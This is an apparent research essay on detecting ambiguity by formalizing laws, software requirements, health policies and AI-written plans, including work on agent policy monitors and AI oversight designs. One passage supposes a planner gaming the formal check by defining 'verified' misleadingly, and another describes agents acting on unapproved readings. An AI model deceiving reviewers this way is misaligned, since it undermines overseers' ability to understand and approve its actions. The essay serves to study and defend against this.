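| Vague terminology | 45% | "appropriate measures within a reasonable timeframe" |
| Delegation to ministers | 25% | a later ministerial decision will settle the details |
| Circular references | 18% | an article applies as modified by another article, which changes it again |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | an eight-hour limit on the working day, which an agreement can extend by up to five hours |

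Few of these examples are ambiguous in the sense of having two definite readings. The first is vague, and the second leaves a gap on purpose. The last is a general rule with an exception, which Catala could represent without conflict, though the exception may be bad policy. None of the four categories covers uncertainty about how "and" and "or" combine or about what an exception applies to, which translation into code is good at exposing.

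Antonakaki and Ioannidis also searched the same laws for 59 patterns, such as "reasonable period" and "by ministerial decision". The search found 214 instances, close to the roughly 218 that Llama put in the first two categories. Most of the model's additional findings were therefore in the other two categories, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis trust least. They expect that it wrongly labelled some delayed starting dates as contradictions and missed circular references that run across two laws.

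Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the prompt three times on five of the laws, and each category's share varied by no more than three percentage points. But the shares could stay the same even if the model flagged different clauses each time. No lawyer has checked the flags. They plan to have two legal practitioners review 50 of them, and call the current results exploratory.

### Measuring disagreement with the DELTA score

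Another approach tests how people apply a text to particular cases. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask raters whether a policy permits each case and whether it prohibits it. A case gets 1 from a rater who thinks the policy permits it, 0 from one who thinks the policy prohibits it, and ½ from one who answers no to both questions. If x is the average score across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 if everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 if they split evenly. The DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

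Suppose 30 people apply the town's rebate rule to four residents. They all agree about a poor pensioner, a disabled worker with a low wage and a healthy thirty-year-old, so each of these cases scores 0. They split 15 to 15 over a wealthy pensioner, so that case scores 1. The rule's DELTA score is 0.25. Without the wealthy pensioner, the score would be 0, so the method depends on someone thinking of the right case.

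The score also combines problems that need different repairs. If a policy doesn't cover a case and every rater answers no to both questions, x is ½ and the disagreement is 1, the same as if they had split evenly, even though they all agree. Dong and colleagues divide the formula into uncertainty within each rater and differences between raters, which can separate gaps in the policy from splits between raters. Even then, the formula doesn't identify the words responsible, and raters may differ because of their politics or because one of them misread the rule.

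Dong and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which GPT-5 generates the cases and the raters' identities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash generates the raters' answers. To test it, they wrote 20 university policies on free speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans (ten Democrats, ten Republicans and ten independents) rated each policy. The automatic scores had only a moderate rank correlation with the human ones (0.48), and the test covered one subject, but the method did better than asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly.

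Direct ratings also failed on 20 policies designed so that the clear-sounding ones would divide the raters. The direct ratings put these policies in nearly the reverse of DELTA's order. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they built this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and that someone could build a similar test against DELTA.

Dong and colleagues used the automatic scores to test whether ambiguity helps people compromise. In online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, ambiguous proposals didn't win more support across opposing groups. This gives some reason to doubt that a council needs ambiguous wording to reach agreement. But they studied comments from the public, and legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently.

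### A fair test of formalization

None of these studies compared the methods on the same texts. To do so, researchers could collect provisions whose ambiguities came to light only after the model's training, for instance through a lawsuit or an official correction. Otherwise the model might repeat published commentary. They could then give each method the same model and budget. Lawyers who didn't know which method produced each finding would decide whether the words allow both readings. The results would favor formalization if it found confirmed ambiguities that the other methods missed, without producing many more false alarms.

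The test should also separate the effect of formalization from the effect of concrete cases. Raters could judge one set of cases generated by a solver and another that a model invented directly from the statute. If they disagreed equally often on both sets, the solver would have added little. The DELTA method already uses GPT-5 to generate cases that comply with one policy and violate another. Two formalizations of the same statute could replace the two policies, and a solver could guarantee that the cases distinguish the formalizations.

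Having lawyers review the 148 cases from the EU provisions would be a cheaper first step. Of the two cases that Vernie and Grabmair describe, one reflects a real dispute and the other a coding mistake. If most of the rest are also coding mistakes, the method is more useful for checking code than for finding ambiguity in the law.

Formalization is unlikely to do better on vague words, which a tree can leave as inputs. It should do better when the problem lies in how several clauses interact, if the formal language can express that interaction. The trees in the EU experiment contain only true-or-false conditions, with no running totals or order of steps, so they couldn't have exposed the ambiguity in the Italian election law, no matter how many models had produced them.

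Real disputes would be the best check on all three methods. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal, who had a model score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out depending on future events. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, a reader could use the scores to pick out the disputed one about 75 percent of the time. Researchers could run a similar test on new statutes by recording every distinguishing case when the law passes, then checking years later which reached court.

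## Repeated formalization of software requirements and procedures

A software requirement is a sentence about what a program must do, such as "the alarm shall sound if the tank overheats". Requirements are usually short, and you can often ask the person who wrote them what they meant. This makes them well suited to an automatic test that detects ambiguity by checking whether translations of the same requirement disagree.

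*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while removing every number that appears more than once gives 1, 3, 5, so this list is a distinguishing case between the two readings.

Yang and colleagues gave language models 1,304 programming tasks, each reworded to make it ambiguous in four ways. The models often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same wording. When asked whether a requirement was ambiguous, they flagged most of the ambiguous ones but also many clear ones, and they were poor at identifying the words responsible.

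You can check a requirement for ambiguity by looking at what a model does with it instead of asking the model. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, which has a model write several programs for one requirement and groups them by their behaviour on test inputs. If there is more than one group, ClarifyGPT treats the requirement as ambiguous. The test inputs may miss a difference between the programs.

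### Five translations of one requirement

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use a solver instead of test inputs. They tried their system, VERIMED, on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. To look for ambiguity, it works as follows:

1. **Fix the vocabulary.** Every translation uses the same 85 variables, such as whether the alarm is on, and the same background facts, such as that a flow rate can't be negative.
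2. **Translate.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates one requirement into logic five times, at a setting that makes its answers vary.
3. **Compare.** For each pair of translations, A and B, the solver looks for a state of the machine that A allows and B forbids, then for one that B allows and A forbids. If neither exists, A and B are equivalent.
4. **Flag.** If the five translations aren't all equivalent, the system flags the requirement and keeps the states it found as distinguishing cases.
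5. **Rewrite.** The model sees these cases and rewrites the requirement. Steps 2 to 4 then start again with the new wording, until all five translations agree.
6. **Review.** The user sees the final wording and can edit it.

The fixed vocabulary avoids the unreliable concept matching that Vernie and Grabmair needed for their trees of EU law. It also settles some questions in advance, because translations can't differ over anything the variables don't express. In a separate test, Hall and Eiers put one defect into each of the 64 requirements and compared each result with the original. The solver missed one defect because the variables didn't express the difference.

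Their example for the ambiguity test is a requirement that the dialysis fluid stay within 33 to 40°C. It doesn't specify whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 are allowed. Suppose three of the translations are:

- A: above 33 and below 40
- B: from 33 to 40, including both
- C: above 33, up to and including 40

The solver's two questions then give these answers for each pair:

| Pair | Allowed only by the first | Allowed only by the second |
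|---|---|---|
| A and B | nothing | 33 and 40 |
| A and C | nothing | 40 |
| B and C | 33 | nothing |

The solver has to search both for states that A allows and B forbids and for states that B allows and A forbids. B allows everything A allows, so the first search alone would find nothing and make A and B look equivalent. The rewritten requirement adds the word "inclusive", which selects B.

A patient is unlikely to notice whether the fluid may be exactly 40°C, but the endpoint matters more in two requirements about air in the blood. The limit for detecting air is 0.2 mL if the flow is "0 to 200 mL/min", and 0.3 mL if it is "200 to 400 mL/min". At exactly 200 mL/min, the requirements conflict if both ranges include that number, and no limit applies if neither does. VERIMED's consistency check wouldn't find the conflict, because it only tests whether at least one state satisfies every requirement,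 and the conflict doesn't arise at a flow of, say, 100 mL/min. The repeated translations revealed the problem because they disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min.

The system flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and none after rewriting. Hall and Eiers also count how many versions each flagged requirement produced, but they list 14 for one requirement, which shouldn't be possible with five translations. So I would rely only on whether a requirement was flagged.

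### What the rewriting changed

The fall from 12 to zero is less impressive than it looks, because the system keeps rewriting until the translations agree. It shows that the model can write sentences that it then translates consistently. These may not be what the author of the requirement meant:

| Subject | Original | Rewritten | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug to prevent clotting | "at the set rate or set volume" | "at exactly the set rate" | removes dosing by volume |
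| Air limit at a flow of 200 mL/min | in both ranges | in the lower range only | sets the limit at 0.2 mL |
| Blood pump, once the dialyzer is confirmed empty | cannot be started | cannot be started "or kept running" | also stops a pump that is already on |
| Conductivity of the fluid | "beyond permissible limits" | below 12.5 or above 16.0 mS/cm | adds numbers from another requirement |

The last change has support elsewhere in the document. The first deletes the phrase that caused the disagreement, so a programmer working from the new sentence would have no reason to build dosing by volume. Putting 200 in the lower range may be the cautious choice, since the machine then reacts to a smaller amount of air, but nothing in the two requirements supports it over the alternative. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a formalization matches the author's intent.

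The user can reject a rewritten sentence, but might accept "less than or equal to 200" because it looks like a harmless clarification. It would be better to ask the author which limit applies at exactly 200 before rewriting. The system in *ClarifySTL* (2026) generates several formalizations of a requirement in a logic for signals that change over time and translates them back into English. A language model then compares the descriptions and writes questions for the user about the differences. Because the system doesn't use a solver, it could miss a difference that the English descriptions don't make clear.

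Concrete cases also help models correct their own answers. Hall and Eiers asked Claude 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation, and let it retry rejected answers up to five times. With no feedback, 55.4 percent of the final answers were correct. This rose to 80 percent when Claude saw which requirements it had violated, and to 98.5 percent when it also saw a counterexample from the solver. But an answer counted as correct if it followed from Claude's own formalization of the requirements, even where that formalization was wrong.

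### A health procedure as a flowchart

A procedure describes what several people should do and in what order, so comparing isolated states of a machine isn't enough. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (Matei, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses the policies of two Japanese municipalities for people at risk of kidney disease from diabetes. The policies set out who should hear about the program, who is eligible and who receives health guidance.

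Matei and colleagues had GPT-5.1 turn each policy into 100 flowcharts that a computer can run. They ran the flowcharts on the same invented patients and calculated five totals for each flowchart, such as the number of notifications sent and the number of patients who received guidance. The totals varied widely between flowcharts of the same policy, which suggested that the policies were ambiguous.

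To find the cause, the system picks two flowcharts with different common results and follows the patients they treat differently. Suppose both flowcharts check a patient's records correctly, but only one then sends her a notification. The difference must come from a decision between those two steps. The system collects such decisions for every patient with different results and looks for the smallest set that explains all the differences. GPT-5.1 then finds the matching passage in the policy and rewrites it, using a supporting document to choose between the interpretations.

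The first city's policy was unclear about eligibility. It lists thresholds for laboratory results and a separate criterion based on "receipts", which are medical billing records that show diabetes, but doesn't specify how the two combine. One flowchart required both, while the other accepted either. This is a real ambiguity, like the grouping of conditions in the town's rebate rule. After GPT-5.1 rewrote the policy, over 90 percent of the new flowcharts gave the same totals.

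But the rewriting also changed who qualifies. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower is worse. One of the original thresholds was an eGFR of 30 to 60, but the new text requires an eGFR below 45, a figure from the supporting document, a program for Tokyo. A woman with blood sugar in the diabetic range, an eGFR of 50 and no protein or albumin in her urine would meet the original laboratory thresholds but not the new ones. The city may have wanted to follow Tokyo, but "30-60" was not ambiguous, so replacing it changed the policy.

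The new text also keeps the line about billing records without explaining how it relates to the rest. According to GPT-5.1's explanation of the change, the laboratory and clinical criteria are decisive, but an official who reads only the policy could still wonder whether billing records are enough. The flowcharts became consistent, but part of the original ambiguity remains for a human reader.

Matei and colleagues point out that their method can find only ambiguities that affect the five totals for the patients they simulate. It could also miss a difference in which patients are counted, because two flowcharts may each select 40 patients for guidance but not the same 40. Similarly, two computations of the Italian election law gave every party the same number of seats but elected different deputies.

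### Translation mistakes that look like ambiguity

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) distinguishes between a formalization having the same meaning as a text and passing an automated check. Agreement between repeated translations is only an automated check. Translations can agree when all of them misstate the text's meaning, and they can disagree when one of them is correct.

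The system wrongly reported an ambiguity in the second Japanese city's policy, which offers a urine test to anyone in category A or category B. The condition is written both in words, "if, and only if, at least one of the following two categories applies", and as a formula, "(Category A) OR (Category B)". One flowchart left out category B and offered the test only to people in category A, and the system reported that the policy was unclear about whether category B counted. GPT-5.1 made the passage longer. After it had rewritten this and three other passages, 70 percent of the new flowcharts gave the same totals. The other 30 percent could reflect remaining ambiguity or more flowchart mistakes of this kind.

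Trusting the most common translation doesn't solve this problem. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with HumanEval/135, a clear programming task. Given a list of numbers, the program must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, because the 0 is smaller than the 6 before it and programmers count positions from zero.

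Dai and colleagues had a model formalize this task 30 times, and only five formalizations were correct. The largest group of equivalent formalizations had eight members, which all wrongly accepted −1 as well as the right answer. A test for disagreement would flag the task as ambiguous even though it is clear, and choosing the most common version would give a wrong one.

In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) try to separate mistranslations from ambiguity. For the requirement "x is positive", x < 0 is a mistranslation, but x > 0 and x ≥ 0 can both be faithful, since people sometimes use "positive" to include zero. Their system, Monty, first removes translations that seem unfaithful, then looks for ambiguity among the rest.

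Monty starts with five candidate formalizations of a sentence about a piece of code. A language model describes each one in English, checks whether every clause of the description matches a clause of the original and vice versa, and scores the match from −1 to 1. Monty drops candidates whose average score over eight attempts is too low. It then tests the rest against the code and picks the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. If both exist, Monty finds a case where they differ and asks the programmer which result is right.

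On the main set of 416 sentences, this made the accepted formalizations more reliable. With a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, 75 percent of first attempts were correct, compared with 91.6 percent of the formalizations that Monty accepted. But Liu and colleagues warn that the score doesn't guarantee correctness. In their example, the sentence says that after an element is inserted into a list at a valid position, the value at that position will be the inserted element. One candidate crashes if the element is "null", the value programmers use for "nothing". Its English description matches the original perfectly, so it passes the filter, and Monty ends up asking the programmer about the null case because of a coding error in the candidate, not an ambiguity in the sentence.

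The study provides little evidence about real ambiguity. Across all 541 sentences, Liu and colleagues could evaluate the question put to the programmer in only 15 cases with one model and 16 with the other. A language model had written all but 39 of the sentences by describing existing formalizations, which may have made them clearer than what people usually write. A program that already had the right formalization also stood in for the programmer. A real programmer might not have thought about the case before, or might realize that neither answer is what they want.

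### When every translation makes the same choice

A model can also hide an ambiguity by choosing the same interpretation every time. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a program has to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy. Since they behaved identically, the test for disagreement would not detect the ambiguity.

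The habit was also wrong here. The requirement came with an example input and its correct output, which showed that the author wanted the other reading. SpecFix, the system built by Jia and colleagues, uses such examples. If none of the programs passes the example, SpecFix repairs one until it passes, then changes the requirement's wording to match the repaired program. In this case, it added that the program should keep only connections that appear exactly once. An example from the author is better evidence of intent than agreement between programs. Without one, SpecFix can only steer the wording towards the model's most likely interpretation, which has the same weakness as the rewriting in VERIMED.

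The formal language can also limit how requirements are read. One dialysis requirement is that the fluid's conductivity "must be" between 12.5 and 16.0. Another requires the machine to bypass the patient's filter if the conductivity goes outside its limits. VERIMED represents all unconditional requirements as facts about the machine, so its separate check for redundant requirements flagged the second one. If the conductivity never leaves the range, the machine never has to bypass the filter. An engineer would more naturally read "must be" as a duty that the machine can fail to meet, and the bypass as protection for the patient when it does. Repeated translations couldn't have revealed this second reading, because they would all represent the first requirement as a fact. Hall and Eiers advise engineers to review such findings rather than treat them as verdicts. VERIMED's logic also describes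 only one moment at a time, so it can't properly express a requirement that a pump stop and then remain stopped.

Using several models, as in the EU law experiment, may expose a tendency specific to one of them. Dai and colleagues instead have one model write in two formal languages. They collect ten formalizations of a task, cut them into fragments and build both languages from the fragments. A solver chooses the cuts so that each original formalization has a different structure in the two languages. The model therefore can't write the same formula twice with different names. Dai and colleagues accept a formalization only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

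Formalizing the same task in different languages is meant to catch mistakes, and it helps somewhat. When two formalizations in the same language were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 25.2 percent of the time on one set of programming tasks and 10.1 percent on another. For pairs in different languages, these figures fell to 21.9 and 5.7 percent.

The method also exposed an ambiguity in a task called HumanEval/154. The program must decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The rotations of "abc" are "abc", "bca" and "cab". The description doesn't explicitly cover an empty word. Programmers usually treat the empty string as part of every string, which makes the answer "true", but someone could also think that an empty word isn't there to be found. The model's formalizations divided as follows:

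| Language | Empty word gives "true" | Empty word gives "false" | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic (22 valid attempts) | 13 | 2 | 7, all different |
| First new language (10 attempts) | 0 | 8 | 2, both different |
| Second new language (10 attempts) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who used only the second new language would have seen perfect agreement and no sign of ambiguity, but most attempts in the first agreed on the opposite answer. Dai and colleagues came across this case while inspecting results by hand, so it doesn't show how often a second language would reveal an ambiguity that repeated translation misses.

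Ordinary logic did produce both readings here, but five attempts drawn at random from the 22 would include the "false" reading only about 41 percent of the time. If a second reading has a 10 percent chance of appearing in each translation, five translations will miss it 59 percent of the time, and 30 will miss it 4 percent of the time. VERIMED may therefore have missed a second reading in some of the 52 dialysis requirements it didn't flag, because it translated each one only five times.

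Taking more samples also produces more mistakes to check. The 22 attempts in ordinary logic fell into nine groups, so an engineer would have had to investigate eight alternatives to the most common version. In the two new languages, 18 of the 20 attempts fell into two groups, and to choose between them the engineer would only have to ask the author what should happen if the word is empty.

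## Formalizing the plans that AI systems write

A language model usually writes its plans in ordinary language, so they can be ambiguous in the same ways as a statute or a software requirement. This ambiguity matters most when one system writes a plan and others judge it and carry it out, because they can rely only on the wording.

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, recommends this division of labour for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. He contrasts a single agent, whose plans may be hidden inside it, with an *open agency*, in which people state a goal, several generative models propose different plans, and independent critics help choose between them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and monitoring shows where the plan needs revising. Large models could fill any or all of these roles. *Framework for a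 Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis, also favours structured workflows over autonomous agents.

David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed a more formal design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). In this design, people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the world together, and AI services called elicitors help people express what they want in the language of that model. Other systems search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a model checker tries to prove limits on how badly it could turn out. People with a stake in the outcome then read reports on the policy and decide whether to deploy it. Dalrymple now considers this draft largely outdated and has replaced it with Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that aims to use AI to make mathematical modelling and formal verification much faster and more widely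 applicable.

Both designs let people and critics examine a plan before anyone acts on it. Drexler suggests that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", but an ambiguous plan can look well explained. If a reviewer approves one reading and the agent follows another, the agent does something nobody approved, even though nobody has broken a rule.

Adding critics can make an ambiguity in a plan harder to notice. Suppose a plan has two readings. One critic assumes the first and approves the plan because it is cheap, while another assumes the second and approves it because it is safe. The plan passes both checks, even though it may not be both cheap and safe under either reading.

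### A plan to delete customer records

Suppose a company is replacing a server that holds the records of 1,000 customers. An AI system proposes this step: "copy each customer's records to the new server and delete the originals once the copy is verified". "The copy" could mean one customer's copy or the copy of the whole collection, which gives two readings:

```
Per customer:  delete c's originals only if c's copy is verified
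All together:  delete c's originals only if every customer's copy is verified
```

If 999 copies pass their check and one fails, the first reading allows 999 deletions and the second allows none. With n customers and k failed checks, the first allows n − k deletions, while the second allows n if k is zero and none otherwise. The totals are the same only if every copy passes or every copy fails, so a solver could show the difference using just two customers, one whose copy has passed and one whose copy hasn't.

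A trial run probably wouldn't reveal the difference. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, a trial with ten customers has only about a 1 percent chance of including a failure, compared with about 63 percent for the full run.

Neither reading is obviously right. Deleting each customer's originals separately frees space sooner, but if a fault in the new server caused the failed check, the company can't simply go back to the old one. Waiting for every copy keeps the old server complete. But if customers can still change their records there, a longer wait allows more changes that the copies don't include, and the deletion would destroy them.

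The reviewer doesn't need to see any logic to choose. The system could ask: "999 copies have passed the check and one has failed. Should the agent delete the 999 verified originals now, or keep all 1,000 until the last copy passes?" If the reviewer wants to wait, the planner can change the step to "delete no originals until every customer's copy has been verified". The reviewer might also find neither answer good enough and ask for a month's delay. The question also shows that the step doesn't cover what the agent should do about the failed copy.

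Coding the second reading carelessly creates another problem. "Every copy is verified" looks equivalent to "every customer's copy is verified", but a program that goes through a list of copies will ignore a customer whose records nobody copied. The three versions allow these numbers of deletions:

| Situation | Per customer | Every customer's copy verified | Every existing copy verified |
|---|---|---|---|
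| All 1,000 copies pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 999 pass, one fails | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| 999 pass, one was never made | 999 | 0 | **1,000** |
| No copies made yet | 0 | 0 | **1,000** |

In logic, a statement about every item on an empty list is true. Before any copying starts, there are no copies, so "every existing copy is verified" is true and the program in the last column would let the agent delete everything. The company could hardly have meant this, so it is a coding mistake rather than a third reading. The test with one failed check wouldn't expose the mistake, because the last two columns have the same result in that row.

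### Turning an agent's rules into Datalog

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translates policies, the rules about what an agent may do, rather than plans. Its system, FORGE, expresses the policies in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. When an agent tries to act, for instance by sending an email, FORGE holds the action and applies the rules to it and the events that led up to it. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows a default.

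In this notation, the two readings of the deletion step could look like this:

```
Per customer:  Deny(a) :- DeletesOriginal(a, c), not Verified(c).
All together:  Deny(a) :- DeletesOriginal(a, c), Customer(d), not Verified(d).
```

The second rule denies action a if it deletes customer c's originals while any customer d lacks a verified copy. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, much as the British Nationality Act program did. This is cautious here, because a copy that was never checked counts as unverified. If the translator had written "deny if the check failed", the rule would have allowed the deletion when no check had run.

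A monitor like FORGE could narrow the gap between what people approve and what the agent does. If the reviewer has approved the second rule, the monitor will block a deletion after 999 successful checks, however the agent interprets the prose. But it only blocks actions, so it can't make the agent copy anything. It also needs accurate facts, because if `Verified` depends on the agent's own report, a mistaken report is enough to allow the deletion.

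Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service with three language models as agents. Enforcing a Datalog version of the airline's rules raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, though one model did slightly worse. This benefit depends on having the right rules, and they stress that machine translation of a policy carries no formal guarantee. Their method for translating one automatically has five parts:

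1. **Split.** Divide the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single permission, prohibition or change.
2. **Check coverage.** Make sure that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement.
3. **Check faithfulness.** Have a model describe each rule in English without seeing the original requirement, then compare the two.
4. **Check the facts.** Use recorded runs to see how the system labels its data, because a rule that looks for the wrong label never applies and gives no error.
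5. **Compare decisions.** Have a model judge which recorded actions the original policy allows, and revise the rules until they agree with it, unless the judge turns out to be wrong.

The coverage check wouldn't detect the ambiguity in the deletion step, since either Datalog rule covers the step. The faithfulness check might detect it, if the model making the comparison noticed that the English description was more definite than the original. But each rule is faithful to one reading, so both could pass. The first step could also settle the ambiguity before anyone writes a rule.

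Palumbo and colleagues ran the translation method five times on the airline policy, using recordings of ten tasks, and tested each translated policy in 15 trials on three other tasks. Two of the translated policies succeeded in every trial, as did a version written by hand, and the worst succeeded in ten. On average, the translated policies succeeded in 89.3 percent of trials.

Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in the same task. The main cause was a mistake about how conditions combine. One way to qualify for a cancellation is to have travel insurance and a reason that it covers, such as illness, but there are other ways that don't require a covered reason. The translated policy demanded one from everybody. In outline:

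```
Original:     other grounds, or (insurance and covered reason)
Translation:  (other grounds or insurance) and covered reason
```

These have the same structure as the two readings of the town's rebate rule. Palumbo and colleagues treat the difference as a translation error rather than an ambiguity in the airline's policy.

Every translated policy had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. But those recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge considered violations, so a rule against all cancellations would have passed too. The faulty policy and a correct one would have given different results for a customer who qualifies to cancel on other grounds and has no covered reason. Searching for cases where the two policies differ could have exposed the mistake without a recording of that customer.

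Another experiment produced an example closer to a plan, in which users ask an agent to "delete the largest file". FORGE checks that the agent has chosen the right file by finding the largest one in a list the agent has read. But once the agent deletes that file and reads the list again, the next file becomes the largest, and the original request seems to authorize deleting it too. Which file is "largest" depends on when you check, as with "already" in the Italian election law.

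Palumbo and colleagues fixed this with a rule that blocks the deletion if any list the agent has read points to a different file. The rule is safe but strict. If someone uploads a larger file between two readings, before the agent has deleted anything, the lists disagree and the agent can't delete either file. They also added a rule for actions with an empty destination field, because a check of every destination passes automatically if there are none, just as a check of every copy passes before any copies exist.

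These examples show that writing an instruction as a formal rule can expose questions about time and missing values, but not how often it does. Palumbo and colleagues recognize that a failed check can come from an ambiguity in the source, but they report success rates, not the number of ambiguities that translation found or missed. The Japanese health procedures that Matei and colleagues turned into flowcharts resemble plans more closely, but they were municipal policies, not plans written by a model.

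A direct test could use plans that models wrote for real tasks. Researchers would ask reviewers what should happen in cases where the plan could be read in more than one way, then let an agent carry out the plan on a copy of the system. They could count how often the agent did something the reviewers had ruled out, with and without formalization.

### How far plans resemble laws

A plan is much easier to repair than a statute. Only Congress can rewrite the proration rule in section 121, but a planner can rewrite an ambiguous step in seconds, before anyone has relied on it. A plan also often applies to known facts. The company knows who its 1,000 customers are, while a legislature has to write for people and circumstances it can't foresee. Few plans contain a political compromise that could collapse once someone asks what it means.

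You can also ask the planner which reading it meant, but its answer shouldn't settle the question. A language model may write "once the copy is verified" without having chosen either reading, and come up with a plausible answer only when asked. Even if the answer is accurate, the company cares about what the reviewer is willing to approve, so the planner's reply is useful as a proposal for the reviewer to accept or reject.

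People can challenge a legal decision in court, sometimes years later, but an agent can delete 999 records in minutes, and an appeal can't restore them. Finding ambiguity beforehand therefore matters more for an agent's plan than for a legal text, at least for steps that can't be undone.

One weakness of the analogy is that the same model may write the plan, translate it and carry it out. Palumbo and colleagues used one model as both translator and judge, and acknowledge that if it misreads a condition in both roles, no disagreement will appear. Similarly, if the planner, translator and agent all take "the copy" to mean one customer's copy, automated comparisons will find no disagreement, even though the human reviewer expects the agent to wait for all 1,000 copies.

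A translation can also turn a vague word into a label without defining it, like "low income" in the rebate rule. Both Datalog rules for the deletion step contain `Verified`, but neither defines it. It could mean that a file with the right name exists on the new server, that the two files have identical contents, or that someone has opened the copy and found it usable. In the airline's rules, the label for a covered reason relied on a program that searched the customer's messages. In the task with the blocked cancellations, that program didn't recognize the customer's phrasing. The hand-written policy used a similar label but let the customer qualify in other ways.

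A planner could also exploit the test by defining a term precisely but misleadingly. Suppose a plan defines "verified" as "the copy command finished without reporting an error". Every translation would agree, but a reviewer who sees "verified" later in the plan might assume that something had compared the files. Legislators can mislead the public too, but their bills don't usually have to pass a test of whether translations agree. If developers train or select planners for plans that pass such a test, they reward wording that models translate consistently, whether or not people understand it. VERIMED has a milder form of this problem, since it rewrites requirements until its own translations agree. A commenter on Dalrymple's post makes the related point that a system that can find a policy to satisfy a formal requirement also puts "adversarial pressure" on that requirement.

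### A checked proof that differs from the written one

A formal version that a computer has checked can still differ from the original text, as in a recent example from mathematics. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step. OpenAI described the Lean version as a formalization of the written results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two versions in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that those parts don't match.

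One step in the proof bounds a function's derivatives using the derivatives of another function. To bound derivatives up to order m, the written proof needs the other function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean result needs them up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. In a later step about pressure, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but point out that it doesn't verify the proof written in the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but mathematicians who want to use one of its intermediate results still have to check that result themselves.

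In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model instead wrote a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which someone could wrongly take as confirmation of the original proof.

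A translator could repair a plan in the same way. Suppose the plan tells the agent to delete the originals "once every copy is verified", and the translator sensibly writes a rule that requires a verified copy for every customer. The checks succeed and the reviewer approves the plan. If the agent works from the prose, it may verify every copy on its list and then delete the only records of a customer whose data nobody copied. The formal plan protects the records only if it controls what the agent does. This is worse than the mathematical case, where the Lean proof still establishes the theorem whatever happens to the paper.

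Lean translations can also hide gaps. In Lean's library, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. If a text defines a number as the smallest with some property, and no number has that property, a translation can use 0 without raising an error. Similarly, the New Zealand rebate program treated a household without dependants as having one.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether such a definition refers to anything, even if the program could solve the halting problem by deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. They call this resolving ambiguity, though an undefined number is closer to a gap than to a sentence with two readings. The proof relies on questions about infinitely many numbers, so a program can still check whether each of 1,000 customers has a copy, but no translator can be reliable for every possible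 text.

### Other translators, back-translation and formal plans

Using different models for planning and translation should expose some, but not all, shared habits. It would help if one of the translators were the model that will carry out the plan, because its interpretation determines what happens. The reviewer should also answer questions about a few concrete cases before seeing any translation. Otherwise, a reviewer who hadn't thought about failed copies may accept the translation's answer.

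Translating the formal version back into English lets a reviewer read it. Palumbo and colleagues hide the original from the back-translator, which makes it harder for the translator to smooth over differences between the original and the formal version. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody still has to check the new English against both the formal version and the original text. This is manageable for a sentence such as "no original may be deleted while any customer's copy is unverified", but much harder for a long text.

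Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows how badly AI formalization can go. The project produced around 500,000 lines of code, and other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta reported that it had formalized 56 percent of one book's target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community who examined that book, concluded that none of its statements had an accurate formalization.

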